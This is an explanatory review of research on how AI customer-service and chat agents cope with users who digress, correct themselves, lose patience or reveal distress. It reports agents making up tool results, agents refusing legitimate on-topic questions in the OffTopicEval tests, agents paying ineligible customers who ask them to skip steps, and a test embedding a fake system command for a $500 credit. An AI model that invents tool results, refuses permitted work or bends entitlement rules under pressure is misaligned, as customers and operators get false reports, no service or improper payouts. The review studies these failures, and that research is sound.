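However, repair doesn't always follow a mistake. *The Art of Repair in Human-Agent Conversations* classifies the repairs in 21 work-related chats. Users corrected facts, but they also refined the style, added context and reframed their requests. The paper treats these repairs as an ordinary part of working with a chatbot, so a correction alone doesn't prove that the chatbot failed.

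### Failures that nobody objects to

Correction can only work if the user notices the problem and says so. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) examined 100,000 English-language conversations from WildChat and identified failures in 63% of them. In 79% of the failed conversations, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. The user reacted to the failure in 12%, and reacted to some problems but not others in the remaining 9%.

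They sorted the failures that users missed into eight types, or archetypes, and one conversation could belong to several.

| Archetype | What happens |
|---|---|
| Walkaway | The user leaves without getting what they wanted and without complaining. |
| Silent mismatch | The reply serves a different goal from the user's, but is plausible enough that nobody remarks on it. |
| Confidence trap | The chatbot states something false with certainty and the user accepts it. |
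| Drift | The conversation loses its connection with the user's original goal. |
| Death spiral | The user keeps asking or correcting, and the chatbot keeps giving much the same reply. |
| Contradiction unravel | The chatbot contradicts an earlier statement without acknowledging the change. |
| Partial recovery | The user or the chatbot catches a problem, but the correction is incomplete. |
| Mystery failure | The user doesn't get what they wanted, for no identifiable reason. |

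The first three were the most common, and each outnumbered the failures that users visibly reacted to. Only ten conversations were mystery failures.

Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, did the labelling. Three models first tagged each message for signals such as factual errors or user corrections. Opus then read a summary of the tags, without the conversation, and decided whether a failure had occurred and, if so, what type. In a sample of 10,000 conversations, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 agreed with Opus on whether a failure had occurred 94% of the time, compared with 86% when both read only the conversations.

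Potts and Sudhof chose the method with the higher agreement, but two models reading the same summary may agree even if it is wrong. The tags were less consistent, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1) of 0.49 for factual errors and 0.46 for false confidence.

The 79% figure also depends on how short the conversations were. In 63% of them, the user sent only one message and so had no later message in which to object. In conversations with more than one user message, 50% of failures drew no sign from the user. Even at this lower rate, an agent that treats silence as success will miss many of its mistakes.

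The chatbots in WildChat were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single messages to four newer models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, which was almost inevitable because each test included only one user message. Opus also judged all the replies, including its own.

Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and see that it doesn't work. Airline customers can't test what an agent tells them about baggage rules in the same way, and may not find out that it was wrong until they get to the airport.

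### Why users rephrase or give up

People who do notice a mistake may still not explain it. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 people, 11 of whom regularly used chatbots for complex work such as coding and research. Many said they usually just sent the request again, and one put this down to "sheer laziness". When that failed, they started a new conversation, tried another model or did the work themselves. One person gave up if the chatbot got basic things wrong more than twice. The five less experienced users were especially likely to give up, and some hadn't known they could give feedback.

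The researchers identified four barriers:

- *Common ground.* The chatbot loses track of the goal, and restating it feels like more work than starting again. One person said that after two or three rounds of feedback, the chatbot just reworked its previous answers.
- *Verifiability.* Users can't easily tell whether the chatbot has acted on their feedback. Under time pressure, they skim the result or accept it unchecked.
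- *Communication.* Users know that something is wrong but can't put it into words, and the chatbot doesn't ask. One said, "Explaining why is hard."
- *Informativeness.* The chatbot leaves things out or changes things nobody mentioned, while users send messages such as "try again" that give it little to go on.

Rephrasing is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know what went wrong. It takes little effort, and a detailed explanation may work no better, as the user who wanted to read about Nancy B. found with the first two corrections.

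Sharma and colleagues then built a version of ChatGPT that made it easier to give feedback. Users could highlight a passage and comment on it, compare two versions side by side, or open a panel in which the model asked questions to turn a vague complaint into a specific instruction. Twenty people each did one writing task with this version and another with ordinary ChatGPT, and gave better and more frequent feedback with the new one. But they had to spend at least 20 minutes on each task, so they couldn't give up early the way many of the people interviewed had.

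## What happens to a task when the user digresses, loses patience or asks for the impossible?

When a chatbot that only answers questions misunderstands a message, the user gets a bad answer and can ask again. A task agent also changes records, so a misunderstanding can leave an airline customer with the wrong flight, two flights or none.

Most task agents work in a loop. At each step, the language model reads the conversation so far, writes some reasoning, and either calls a tool, such as a flight search, or sends the customer a message. The tool's result or the customer's reply joins the conversation before the next step. Tests usually limit the number of steps, and an agent that reaches the limit fails the task.

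Off-topic talk can derail this loop in several ways. Answering a question about cats takes at least one step that doesn't advance the booking. It also adds text that the model has to read past later to see that it still needs a date. And the question may prompt the model to search for a tool that doesn't exist.

### Difficult customers who still supply every fact

Shim and colleagues measured how much each kind of talk hurts the agent's performance, using their difficult simulated customers who still tell the agent everything it needs. They started with a cooperative customer, played by GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. They split the customer's goal into separate facts and tracked which ones the customer had mentioned. If the customer tried to leave early, its message also had to include the remaining facts. Another check caught customers who approved a booking and ended the chat in the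 same message, before the agent could make the booking.

They then altered this cooperative customer in four ways:

- *Unavailable services.* The customer had extra wishes that the agent's tools could not fulfil, such as a special meal on a flight. The agent only had to decline them and carry on.
- *Digression.* The customer added unrelated questions, opinions or stories to its messages, and complained if the agent ignored them.
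- *Impatience.* The customer could lose its temper when the agent reported a failure, or when the agent had all the facts and still hadn't finished. The chance of an outburst rose each time, and after the first one the customer stayed cynical.
- *Fragments.* The customer sent very short messages, such as "Book train, 2", or unfinished ones, such as "I want to res". If a message broke off before a fact, the customer had to supply that fact later.

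The tests used 157 scenarios from *τ-bench* and 89 from MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about booking restaurants, hotels, trains and taxis. Shim and colleagues removed the option to transfer the customer to a person, which agents overused with difficult customers. Five models attempted every scenario four times with each kind of customer, taking at most 30 steps per attempt. Shim and colleagues scored each attempt by the final state of the database, as Yao and colleagues had.

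| Customer | Average fall in success | GPT-4.1-mini's success, *τ-bench* | Qwen3 235B's success, MultiWOZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | – | 45.5% | 77.8% |
| Digressing | 29.1% | 39.5% | 57.3% |
| Sending fragments | 17.7% | 45.4% | 69.9% |
| Wanting unavailable services | 12.3% | 41.7% | 62.4% |
| Impatient | 10.6% | 45.1% | 69.4% |

Shim and colleagues report the average for digression, and the other averages are calculated from their results in the same way. Each average covers five models and two tests, and measures how far success fell relative to the same model's success with cooperative customers. Weak models therefore have a large effect on the averages. For example, GPT-4.1-nano's drop from 12.0% to 6.8% on *τ-bench* counts as a 43% fall. In percentage points, digression lowered success by about 11 on average, and by only 3.4 for GPT-4.1-mini on MultiWOZ.

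On *τ-bench*, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate barely changed when customers were only impatient or only wrote in fragments, but it fell to 38.1% when they combined the two. Real customers who are losing patience may well type less, so the combination is worth testing.

### How each behaviour derails the loop

When customers wanted unavailable services, agents looked for tools that did not exist. In MultiWOZ, an agent has to look up the instructions for each booking tool before using it. GPT-4.1-mini hardly ever looked up the same instructions twice for a cooperative customer, but it averaged 0.57 repeats per conversation when the customer wanted something unavailable. GPT-4.1-nano ran out of steps in 26% of these conversations, up from 15%. Qwen3 235B rarely repeated a look-up, but it made up tool results more than once per conversation on average, about three times as often as with cooperative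 customers. Such an agent could tell a customer that it has reserved a window seat when it has no way to reserve one.

Digression mostly led to unfinished tasks. In the MultiWOZ conversations, the number of cases in which Qwen3 235B made no booking of the type the customer wanted rose from 59 to 189. Customers complained most about GPT-4.1-nano ignoring their remarks. Each complaint gave it another message to handle, and it ran out of steps in 44% of its MultiWOZ conversations.

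When customers were impatient, the share of GPT-4.1-mini's MultiWOZ messages that contained an apology rose from 1% to 14%, and Llama 3.1 70B's rose from 16% to 35%. A message that only apologises uses up a step and makes the customer wait through another message. Shim and colleagues think this explains why the more apologetic models' performance fell the most. But GPT-4.1-nano apologised in 36% of its messages to impatient customers on MultiWOZ and did slightly better with them than with cooperative ones. The failures may also have led to the apologies, since these customers lost their temper when an agent was already failing.

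Fragments led agents to call tools with parameters that the tools do not have. On MultiWOZ, GPT-4.1-mini did this about twice as often with fragments. It almost never happened on *τ-bench*, probably because the prompt there already contains the instructions for every tool. Developers with only a few tools can also put all the instructions in the prompt.

The 30-step limit explains only part of these losses. When Shim and colleagues allowed 50 steps on MultiWOZ, Qwen3 30B's success rate with digressing customers rose from 27.2% to 34.6%, still below its 47.8% with cooperative customers.

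### Training on difficult customers

Companies that want a cheap agent often train a small model on examples of their own tasks. Shim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B this way on 1,308 successful MultiWOZ conversations between GPT-4.1-mini and simulated customers. After training only on conversations with cooperative customers, the model succeeded with 91.6% of cooperative customers but only 61.2% of those who wanted unavailable services. Its average success rate across the five kinds of customer was 78.8%.

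They then trained the model on the same number of conversations, 40% with cooperative customers and 15% with each difficult kind. The average success rate rose to 86.9%, and the rate with customers who wanted unavailable services rose to 85.7%. Results with cooperative customers did not get worse, reaching 93.5%. Doubling the share of fragments improved results on them but slightly lowered the others, so the average hardly changed.

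The same simulator produced the customers for training and testing. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning patterns in the simulator's behavior, and the gain could be smaller with real customers.

### Customers who change their goal or correct themselves

A digressing customer still wants the original booking, whereas *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) covers customers who move on to another goal, such as a bank customer who checks recent transactions and then disputes one. Its 315 tasks are set in a bank, an airline and a shop, and it measures how many turns an agent takes to acknowledge the new goal, to use a relevant tool and to achieve the goal. If the customer changes goal at turn 10 and the agent does these things at turns 12, 13 and 15, its recovery times are 2, 3 and 5 turns.

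An agent counted as having recovered if it acknowledged the customer's new goal without transferring them to a person, even if it never achieved the goal. On the newly written airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of goal changes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6%. Gemini often carried on with the old plan for several turns. Claude still had the highest overall score on these tasks, 69.9% against GPT-4o's 59.5%, so a higher recovery rate did not guarantee better results overall.

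Agents also repeated tool calls. In the new shop tasks, Rana and colleagues classed 89.1% of GPT-4o's tool calls as redundant, mainly because it made identical look-ups in neighbouring turns. They also penalised more than two calls to one tool in a batch, though such calls may be reasonable when a customer has three orders. The simulated customers often announced their change of goal, so the results are weak evidence of how agents handle customers who change course without warning.

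Newer models still struggle with customers who correct themselves. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) tested customer-service agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 14 kinds of simulated customer. The agents resolved 66% of requests from plain, cooperative customers and fewer from every other kind. The hardest customers gave a wrong detail and corrected it in their next message, which cut the success rate to less than half that for cooperative customers. Many agents had already acted on the wrong detail, for example by paying out money, and did not undo the action after the correction.

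The same thing can happen with reply (C), "No, I said Leeds, not Leipzig." People can repair a misunderstanding in the third turn because usually nothing irreversible has happened by then. An agent that books Leipzig in the second turn has to cancel a ticket as well as correct the misunderstanding. Devanathan and colleagues recommend asking for confirmation before any action that changes a record. Their test paired each request with only one kind of customer, so some of the difference between customers may come from the requests.

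Some users contradict themselves in a single message. *HoosierHelp* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that help people in Indiana find food, housing and other support among 3,971 real services. One simulated user says, "Thursday morning works for me, but I cannot do Thursday morning." If the agent asks, the user explains which statement is true.

Seven models each had 48 conversations with every kind of user. On average, they chose exactly the right services for:

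- 75% of users who answered clearly
- 73% of impatient users
- 62% of users who asked for something the agent could not do, such as paying a bill
- 58% of rambling users
- 26% of users who contradicted themselves

GPT-5.4's score dropped from 81% with clear users to 19% with contradictory ones. Irrelevant talk did more harm than impatience, as in Shim and colleagues' tests.

Li and colleagues conclude that agents rarely treated a contradiction as something to clear up before searching. The eight-turn limit may also have contributed. Six of the models averaged more than seven turns with contradictory users, and an agent that runs out of turns can't recommend anything. Qwen3.6 35B, which averaged about four turns, did best with these users, at 50%.

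### When the agent has to say no

Users can ask for the impossible without knowing it. In half of the *HoosierHelp* conversations, no service met the conditions the user first gave, and the user would mention an acceptable alternative only if the agent asked. On average, the models chose the right services in 43% of these conversations, compared with 74% when services could meet the user's first conditions.

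When a search finds nothing, the agent has to notice, ask which condition the user could relax, change only that one and search again. Li and colleagues suggest that many agents stopped at the empty result, widened the search too far or lost track of other conditions. If the airline has no return flight on the 14th, its agent should ask whether the 15th would do, and the new flight still has to accept the cat.

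Other requests are possible but against the rules. Devanathan and colleagues included a customer message with a fake system command to issue a $500 travel credit, and no agent issued it. But when customers who did not qualify for a payment simply asked the agent to skip the usual steps, about nine in ten agents paid them. Most of these agents could issue refunds and credits without any software check, so the language model alone decided who qualified. The few that refused mostly had to work through a checklist of conditions before paying.

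An agent cannot grant a request for a window seat if it has no tool to reserve one, but a payment tool works whether or not the customer is entitled to the money. The safer design therefore puts the entitlement check in the tool itself, where polite pressure has no effect.

### Interruptions and silence in speech

Voice agents also have to get the timing right. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 of them with simulated callers in 213 scenarios from an airline, a healthcare employer's personnel office and an IT help desk. If the agent interrupted the caller, its turn-taking score depended on how often it did so, how long their speech overlapped and how quickly it recovered. If the caller interrupted, the score depended on how quickly the agent stopped talking. Otherwise, it depended on how long the agent took to reply.

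No system passed more than half of its conversations on both accuracy and the caller's experience. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5, which takes in speech and produces speech directly, came closest, passing 47% of its conversations on accuracy and 57% on experience. Most of the others used three separate programs to turn speech into text, write a reply and read it aloud. One of these systems, which used GPT-5.4, passed 50% on accuracy but under 1% on experience.

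The main reason was timing. The three most accurate chained systems took more than five seconds on average to reply when they had to use a tool. Callers may take such a silence as a refusal, or start talking again just as the agent replies. Many chained systems also often failed to respond to short utterances, which would include "Sorry, what?"

Bogavelli and colleagues also gave callers a French accent and coffee-shop background noise. Together these lowered the task completion rate by 19 percentage points on average for chained systems, but by less than 5 points for systems that handled speech directly.

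### How closely do simulated customers resemble people?

Nearly all these findings depend on how well a language model imitates a customer. Zhou and colleagues scored simulated customers from 0 to 100 on how closely they matched people. The score averages how closely they matched in four aspects of behaviour (style, how much information the customer gives at once, expressions of doubt, and reactions to errors) with how closely the agent's success rates and the customers' ratings matched those from people. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The best of the 31 simulated customers, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or behave like people scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

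The simulated customers tended to adapt in situations where people would object. GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of its messages, for example by offering an email address instead, while people did so in 8.4% of theirs. One person's complaint began "This is ridiculous". The figures are approximate because Zhou and colleagues identified these reactions by matching words and phrases.

Developers can tell a simulated customer to be more difficult. The prompts in *CRAB-Bench* (2026) call for short replies, few pleasantries and no details until the agent asks for them. But when Zhou and colleagues tried a similar approach on 50 tasks, with a prompt based on their own findings, GPT-5-mini's index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, with some habits becoming more like people's and others less so.

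How customers are simulated also affects the results. Shim and colleagues compared their simulated customers with a simpler version whose prompt merely described the difficult behaviour. When customers both digressed and sent fragments, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded on 87.6% of MultiWOZ tasks with the simpler version and 76.1% with theirs. Human judges found their version more realistic in about 70% of comparisons, but did not compare either version with real customers.

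*UserSWE* bases its simulated users on the real coding sessions described earlier. Only 19% of those sessions opened with a clear description of the problem and a correct idea of its cause. In 53%, the user described the problem clearly but gave no cause. Other users were vague ("The export looks off") or blamed the wrong part of the program. The simulated users reproduce this mix of openings and the way developers' manner changed from turn to turn.

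The researchers then ran four agents on 50 tasks, once with a user who was always clear and correct and once with the realistic pattern. An agent that fixed the problem scored (K + 1 − k)/K, where K is the number of turns allowed and k is the number used. A turn that changed no code counted as half a turn. With five turns allowed, a fix in the first turn scores 1 and a fix in the third scores 0.6. An agent that never fixed the problem scored 0.

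When realistic users replaced ideal ones, GPT-6 Astra's average fell from 0.656 to 0.580, while Claude Opus 5's fell only from 0.688 to 0.668. The gap between the two agents nearly tripled, so a test with only ideal users would have missed most of it. Kimi K3 did slightly better with realistic users.

Simulated customers also represent some people worse than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared them with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on *τ-bench*'s retail tasks. The simulated customers were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Agents scored higher with simulated customers than with real people on moderately difficult tasks but lower on hard ones, so developers can't correct a simulated score by subtracting a fixed amount.

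Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated customers for broad comparisons and then checking a smaller set of tasks with people. Their participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that *τ-bench*'s automatic scoring marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it marked as successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Shim and colleagues also scored success from the database, so an agent that booked the right flight but never answered the question about the cat would count as successful.

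## How can an agent detect that a user has gone off script?

An agent can repair its question, answer an aside or stand down only if it notices that the customer's message does not fit the script. Developers can detect this in several ways, and each works better on some of the five replies to the airline's question than on others.

### Requests the agent was not built for

In 2019, Larson and colleagues published a dataset, now known as CLINC150, that became a standard test of out-of-scope detection. Some of its out-of-scope messages were crowd workers' mistakes, written for one of the 150 intents but matching none of them. The researchers collected the rest by giving workers topics from sites such as Quora and Wikipedia. Only about 69% of the messages they requested as out-of-scope were actually out of scope, which makes such data expensive to collect.

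They compared three methods:

- *Threshold.* The system rejects low-confidence messages, like the airline's chatbot with its cut-off of 0.6.
- *Extra class.* Developers train the classifier on one more intent, "none of these", using examples of out-of-scope messages.
- *Two stages.* One classifier decides whether the message is in scope, and a second one chooses the intent.

BERT, a 2018 language model that developers can train to classify text, chose the right intent for about 96% of in-scope messages, but it detected only 52% of out-of-scope messages with a threshold and 40% with an extra class. Rasa, a chatbot toolkit, detected the most of any system, 66%, after the researchers raised the number of out-of-scope training examples from 100 to 250. Larson and colleagues worried less about in-scope messages that were wrongly rejected, because the fallback reply invites the user to try again.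 That may be optimistic, since many of the Taiwanese bank's customers left after a fallback.

Another method measures how far a message lies from known examples, so it needs no out-of-scope examples. A small language model turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that places messages with similar meanings close together. In the version by Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method*, the training messages for each intent form two clusters, and each cluster has a radius:

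r = μ + λσ

Here μ is the average distance of the cluster's messages from its centre, σ is the standard deviation of those distances, and a larger λ gives a larger radius. For a new message, the system divides the distance to each centre by that cluster's radius and rejects the message if the smallest result is above 1. Suppose μ is 2, σ is 0.4 and λ is 0.5, so the radius is 2.2. A message 3.3 from that centre scores 1.5, and the system rejects it unless it falls within another cluster's radius.

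Xu and colleagues found that every method they tested got worse at spotting out-of-scope messages as the share of known intents grew. They attribute this to overlap, which becomes more likely as the list of intents gets longer. An airline chatbot with a dozen baggage intents, for example, may mistake a question about a cat carrier for one about hand luggage. Part of the decline may come from the measure, F1, which tends to fall when there are fewer out-of-scope messages to find.

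Large language models can find more of the out-of-scope messages in CLINC150 than fine-tuned classifiers, even without training examples. Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, the list of intents and let it answer "out of scope". It found 85.6% of the out-of-scope messages, while RoBERTa, a relative of BERT trained on the full data, found 58.1%. Claude also wrongly rejected more messages. The published scores imply that about 84% of its rejections were right, compared with about 98% of RoBERTa's. Claude typically took about a second per message and RoBERTa about two thousandths of a second.

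Real customers' messages are harder to classify. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches for a company system that handles tens of thousands of user interactions a day. A fast classifier deals with most messages, and a distance-based score picks out the uncertain ones. For these, the language model Llama 3.1 8B chooses between the classifier's three most likely intents and "out of scope".

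The researchers tested the system on 6,492 real messages. When the language model judged all of them, it found 40% of the out-of-scope messages, and this rose to 70% after training on about five messages per intent. The researchers didn't need real out-of-scope messages for training because they paired ordinary messages with three wrong intents and labelled them "out of scope". Precision stayed at about 51%, so about half the messages that the model rejected were in scope.

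*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) looks in a language model's internal activity for signs that a message is out of scope, partly so that developers can see why the system flagged it.

However good these detectors become, they won't catch every off-script message the airline's agent receives. They may catch the question about cats (B) if the agent has no rules on pets, but they let through off-script questions that are in scope, such as the one about checked bags. A detector that reads one message at a time also can't tell what "Forget it" (D) or "No, I said Leeds, not Leipzig" (C) refers to.

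### Signs of repair in words, voice and face

For "Sorry, what?" (A), an agent needs a detector that recognises when someone is starting a repair. Ngo, Rollet and colleagues (2025), in *Mm, Wat?*, built one for spoken Dutch, using recordings of pairs of people describing odd geometric objects to each other. Their detector uses pretrained models to represent the words and sound of each stretch of talk, and adds features that conversation analysts had linked to repair, such as question forms, repeated words, pauses, pitch and loudness.

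The program scored an F1 of 78.9 out of 100 with pretrained representations of the words alone, and 70.6 with the sound alone. Combining them raised the score to 82.1, and adding the hand-picked features raised it to 94.6. But the 94.6 depended on the talk before and after the repair, including what the other person said next. An agent can't use that as evidence, because it would be the agent's own reply, which it hasn't chosen yet. With only the current stretch of talk, the score was 83.6.

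The researchers had also balanced the data so that repairs were about as common as ordinary talk, and they warned that repairs are much rarer in real conversation. In *Do Visual Features Improve Other-Initiated Repair Detection?*, Ngo, Rollet and colleagues (2026) tested the same words-and-sound design on the Dutch recordings without balancing them, and it scored 69.2. Other details of the test changed too, so the lack of balancing may not explain the whole drop.

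The newer work adds video. Conversation analysts have found that people often raise their eyebrows when they have trouble hearing, lower them when they have trouble understanding, and hold still until the other person has dealt with the problem. Adding features such as these raised the score on the Dutch recordings from 69.2 to 79.6. On French video calls between an expert and a novice, the score rose only from 67.0 to 71.1, and the program missed more repairs than it did without video. Without special training, Qwen2.5-Omni, a general-purpose model that takes in text, sound and video, scored 54.1 on the Dutch recordings and 35.4 on the French ones.

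Even the best detector in *Mm, Wat?* missed short, quiet repairs, including one that translates as "sorry again?" Open requests like this matter most to an agent because they don't show what the customer had trouble with. They made up only 6.3% of repairs in the Dutch recordings and almost half in the French ones, though the French recordings had only 47 repairs in seven hours. All the recordings are of people talking to people, who start more repairs than people talking to machines. Text chat has no voice or face, so a detector there has to work from the words.

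### Signs that build up over several turns

A customer may lose patience without ever sending a message that looks odd by itself. In *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024) studied a company's live system that books appointments and directs callers to the right department. Three members of staff judged whether the user was frustrated in each of 555 conversations from one week, and they agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.48).

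The company's existing detector looked for swearing, insults and words for negative emotions. It raised no false alarms, but it caught only 1% of the conversations in which users were frustrated. The researchers compared it with several alternatives.

| Method | Alarms that were right | Frustrated conversations found |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 100% | 1% |
| Sentiment model, last message only | 51% | 58% |
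| Sentiment model, whole conversation | 34% | 92% |
| Classifier using repetition, length and number of turns | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-4o, with a description of the task | 74% | 96% |
| GPT-4o, with two examples as well | 92% | 66% |

Users' messages averaged about three words, and their frustration showed more in repetition and context than in what they said. In one example, a user can come only after 6 p.m. because of work, and the system offers the next available slot anyway. A sentiment model, which classifies wording as positive or negative, detects no anger in the user's answer. It can also classify a whole conversation as negative because of the agent's apologies rather than the user's words.

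GPT-4o was much better at detecting that a user had gone off script when given the whole conversation than when given only the last message. But all the methods raised false alarms when a user turned down several appointment times in a row, which is normal when scheduling. The language models also did poorly on conversations of three turns or fewer.

*TRACE* (2026) combines several signs into one alarm. Some are explicit, such as a thumbs-down, a failed tool call or an abrupt departure. Others are implicit, such as a correction, a repeated question, negative language or a sudden change of subject. The system multiplies its confidence in each sign by a weight and keeps the largest product:

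c = max over s of (w_s × conf_s)

Explicit signs have a weight of 1, strong implicit signs 0.8 and medium ones 0.5. The system passes a session on for investigation if there is any explicit sign or if c, the largest product, is at least 0.7. Because the system does not add the products up, medium signs alone give at most 0.5 and cannot raise an alarm, however many there are. An abrupt departure is useful for finding faults later, but it comes too late for the agent to help that customer.

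These detectors aim to match the judgement of people who read the conversation, which may differ from what users felt. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 English conversations in which users had themselves marked ChatGPT's unsatisfying replies. The detector had to tell from the user's next message whether the user had marked the reply. Its score was the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the threshold is lowered to catch more cases. Guessing scores 17.8%, the share of messages that followed a marked reply. The best detector scored about 33% and GPT-5.1 about 26%.

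When GPT-5.1 also received the chatbot's reply, its score fell to about 20%. The model tended to mistake a change of subject for dissatisfaction, such as when a user moved on to another piece of code. In English, comparing a message with the same user's previous one helped some methods, since a switch to a terse "SHORTER" stands out. This did not clearly help in Polish, Spanish or Japanese, though the samples were small. One Japanese user corrected the chatbot about which television programme they meant, but had not marked the reply as unsatisfying. So an agent that treats every correction as a sign of anger will misjudge some customers.

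### Asking the model at every turn

A language-model agent can also check whether each message fits its task. It may be prompted to do so before replying, or a second model may do the checking. This requires no training data and can take the whole conversation into account. Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 what the user currently wanted and found that its answers were usually right but less accurate after a change of task.

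In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well models recognise the limits of a role. They wrote instructions for 21 agents, such as a bank's helper and a medical scheduler, listing what each could and could not do. They then asked each agent 50 questions within its job and 3,351 outside it. The off-topic questions came from general knowledge exams, so they should be easy to recognise.

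| Model | Off-topic questions refused | On-topic questions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.9% | 94.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 99.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 97.6% | 64.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95.1% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7% | 99.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.5% | 99.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.9% | 99.9% |

The large commercial models of 2025 were good at recognizing off-topic questions, but small models often either answered them or refused on-topic ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered nearly everything, while GPT-4o mini refused a third of on-topic questions. Adding a reminder after each message to go back to the instructions raised Llama 3.3's refusals of off-topic questions to 98.4% and hardly affected its on-topic answers. The same reminder cut the share of on-topic questions that Gemma 3 27B accepted from 74% to 37%. Developers therefore need to test such a reminder on both kinds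 of question.

A small second model that checks for off-script requests can miss them. In an example from *ReIn* (2026), a customer wants to exchange a water bottle and also asks for a wishlist, which the shop's agent can't create. The checking model, Llama 3.2 3B, doesn't flag the request. The main agent correctly says that it can't make wishlists, but it fails the test because it doesn't pass the customer to a person.

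Voice models may also fail to report what they detect. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) used a speech program to read the same 353 tasks in neutral and mildly frustrated voices, with both neutral and frustrated wording. They asked eight models to ignore the words and say whether the voice sounded frustrated. When the wording was neutral, no model recognized the frustrated voice in more than 3.1% of clips. Ten human listeners judged a sample of these voices correctly 65.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

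Most of the models recognised strong anger performed by actors, so they could pick up emotion in a voice. In the two models the researchers could examine internally, a simple classifier could use activity in the layers that process sound to partly tell the two voices apart, but the difference had weakened by the time the model answered. A voice agent may therefore not react to a frustrated customer who chooses polite words, even if its developers told it to listen for frustration.

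### Why so many alarms are false

Suppose a customer-service agent handles 1,000 turns, of which 50 are off script. Its detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 950. It raises 45 true alarms and about 48 false ones, so an alarm is right only about 49% of the time. In general, if b is the share of turns that are off script, r is the share of these that the detector catches, and f is the share of ordinary turns that it wrongly flags, then:

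P(off script | alarm) = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

In this example, the share of alarms that are right is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.0475), or 0.486. The result depends heavily on the base rate b, so scores on balanced data can mislead. About a third of the conversations in Hernandez Caralt and colleagues' sample involved frustration. Given only a description of the task, GPT-4o caught 96% of these and wrongly flagged 17% of the others. If only 5% of conversations involved frustration, the same error rates would give 48 true alarms and about 160 false ones in 1,000 conversations, so fewer than one alarm in four would be right.

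A second detector can reduce false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it would confirm about 40 of the 45 true alarms and only 2 or 3 of the 48 false ones, so when both detectors raise an alarm, the turn is off script about 94% of the time. But an agent that reacts only when both raise an alarm would catch 81% of the off-script turns, down from 90%.

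In practice, detectors don't make their mistakes independently, because they work from the same conversation. A customer who turns down four flights in a row with "no" sends short, repetitive and negative messages. These are three signs of frustration, but the customer may be content. If the second detector repeated half of the first one's false alarms, they would be right only about 63% of the time when both raised an alarm.

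Different kinds of evidence can also overlap. Ngo and colleagues found that the program mostly relied on words, voice and face at the same points in the French and Dutch recordings. A better second sign is one from a separate source, such as a failed payment in the system's records or the customer's answer to a direct question.

An agent should not wait for a second sign after reply (E), "I can't do this. My father has just died." To get one, it would probably have to ask for the return date again, and the customer may leave. Other detectors may also miss this message, because the customer has not complained, repeated anything or asked for an unsupported service. An agent that required two alarms would then ignore the customer who most needs a different reply, which usually does much more harm than a false alarm here. For the other replies, whether one alarm is enough depends on what the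 agent does next, since an unnecessary short question does less harm than an unnecessary transfer to a person.

### Users who give no sign

Lowering the threshold doesn't help when the user gives no sign of trouble. Some users are unhappy but don't say so, as in half of the failures that Potts and Sudhof found in longer conversations. Others don't know that anything is wrong. A customer who asked for a ticket to Leeds may overlook the word "Leipzig" in the confirmation and type "Great, thanks". The agent can find this mistake only by checking the booking against the customer's original request.

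## What should an agent do when a user suddenly reveals distress or danger?

Reply (E), "I can't do this. My father has just died," is easy to understand, but the airline agent's script has no response to it. Other customers may reveal in the middle of a booking that they are thinking of suicide, that they are flying to escape a violent partner, or that the person beside them has collapsed. The bereaved customer mainly needs the agent to stop asking about dates, but these customers may need help from a person, perhaps within minutes.

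### What call-takers do with the form

People who work from a script face the same problem. *Transformative practice and its interactional challenges in COVID-19 telephone contact tracing* (Slembrouck, Vandenbroucke and colleagues, 2023) examines 220 calls to people in Flanders, most of them newly infected. The callers worked through a list of on-screen questions. They were instructed to be caring, but many had come from other service jobs, such as flight attendant, and had little training in responding to distress.

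One elderly woman told her tracer that she had recently lost her husband and was in a dispute with neighbours who had damaged her home. The tracer paused the script, and they spent more than half of the 35-minute call on the woman's troubles. The tracer said little, mostly "yes", "I'm sorry to hear that" and "it's not pleasant", which let the woman keep talking.

Another patient said she had met strangers on Saturday because someone had run into her car outside her home. The tracer said "okay", noted that the contact was "all from a distance", and moved to the next question. The patient became audibly frustrated and later mentioned the accident again, but the tracer never acknowledged it. Calls like the widow's were rare, and virtually all the others kept much closer to the script.

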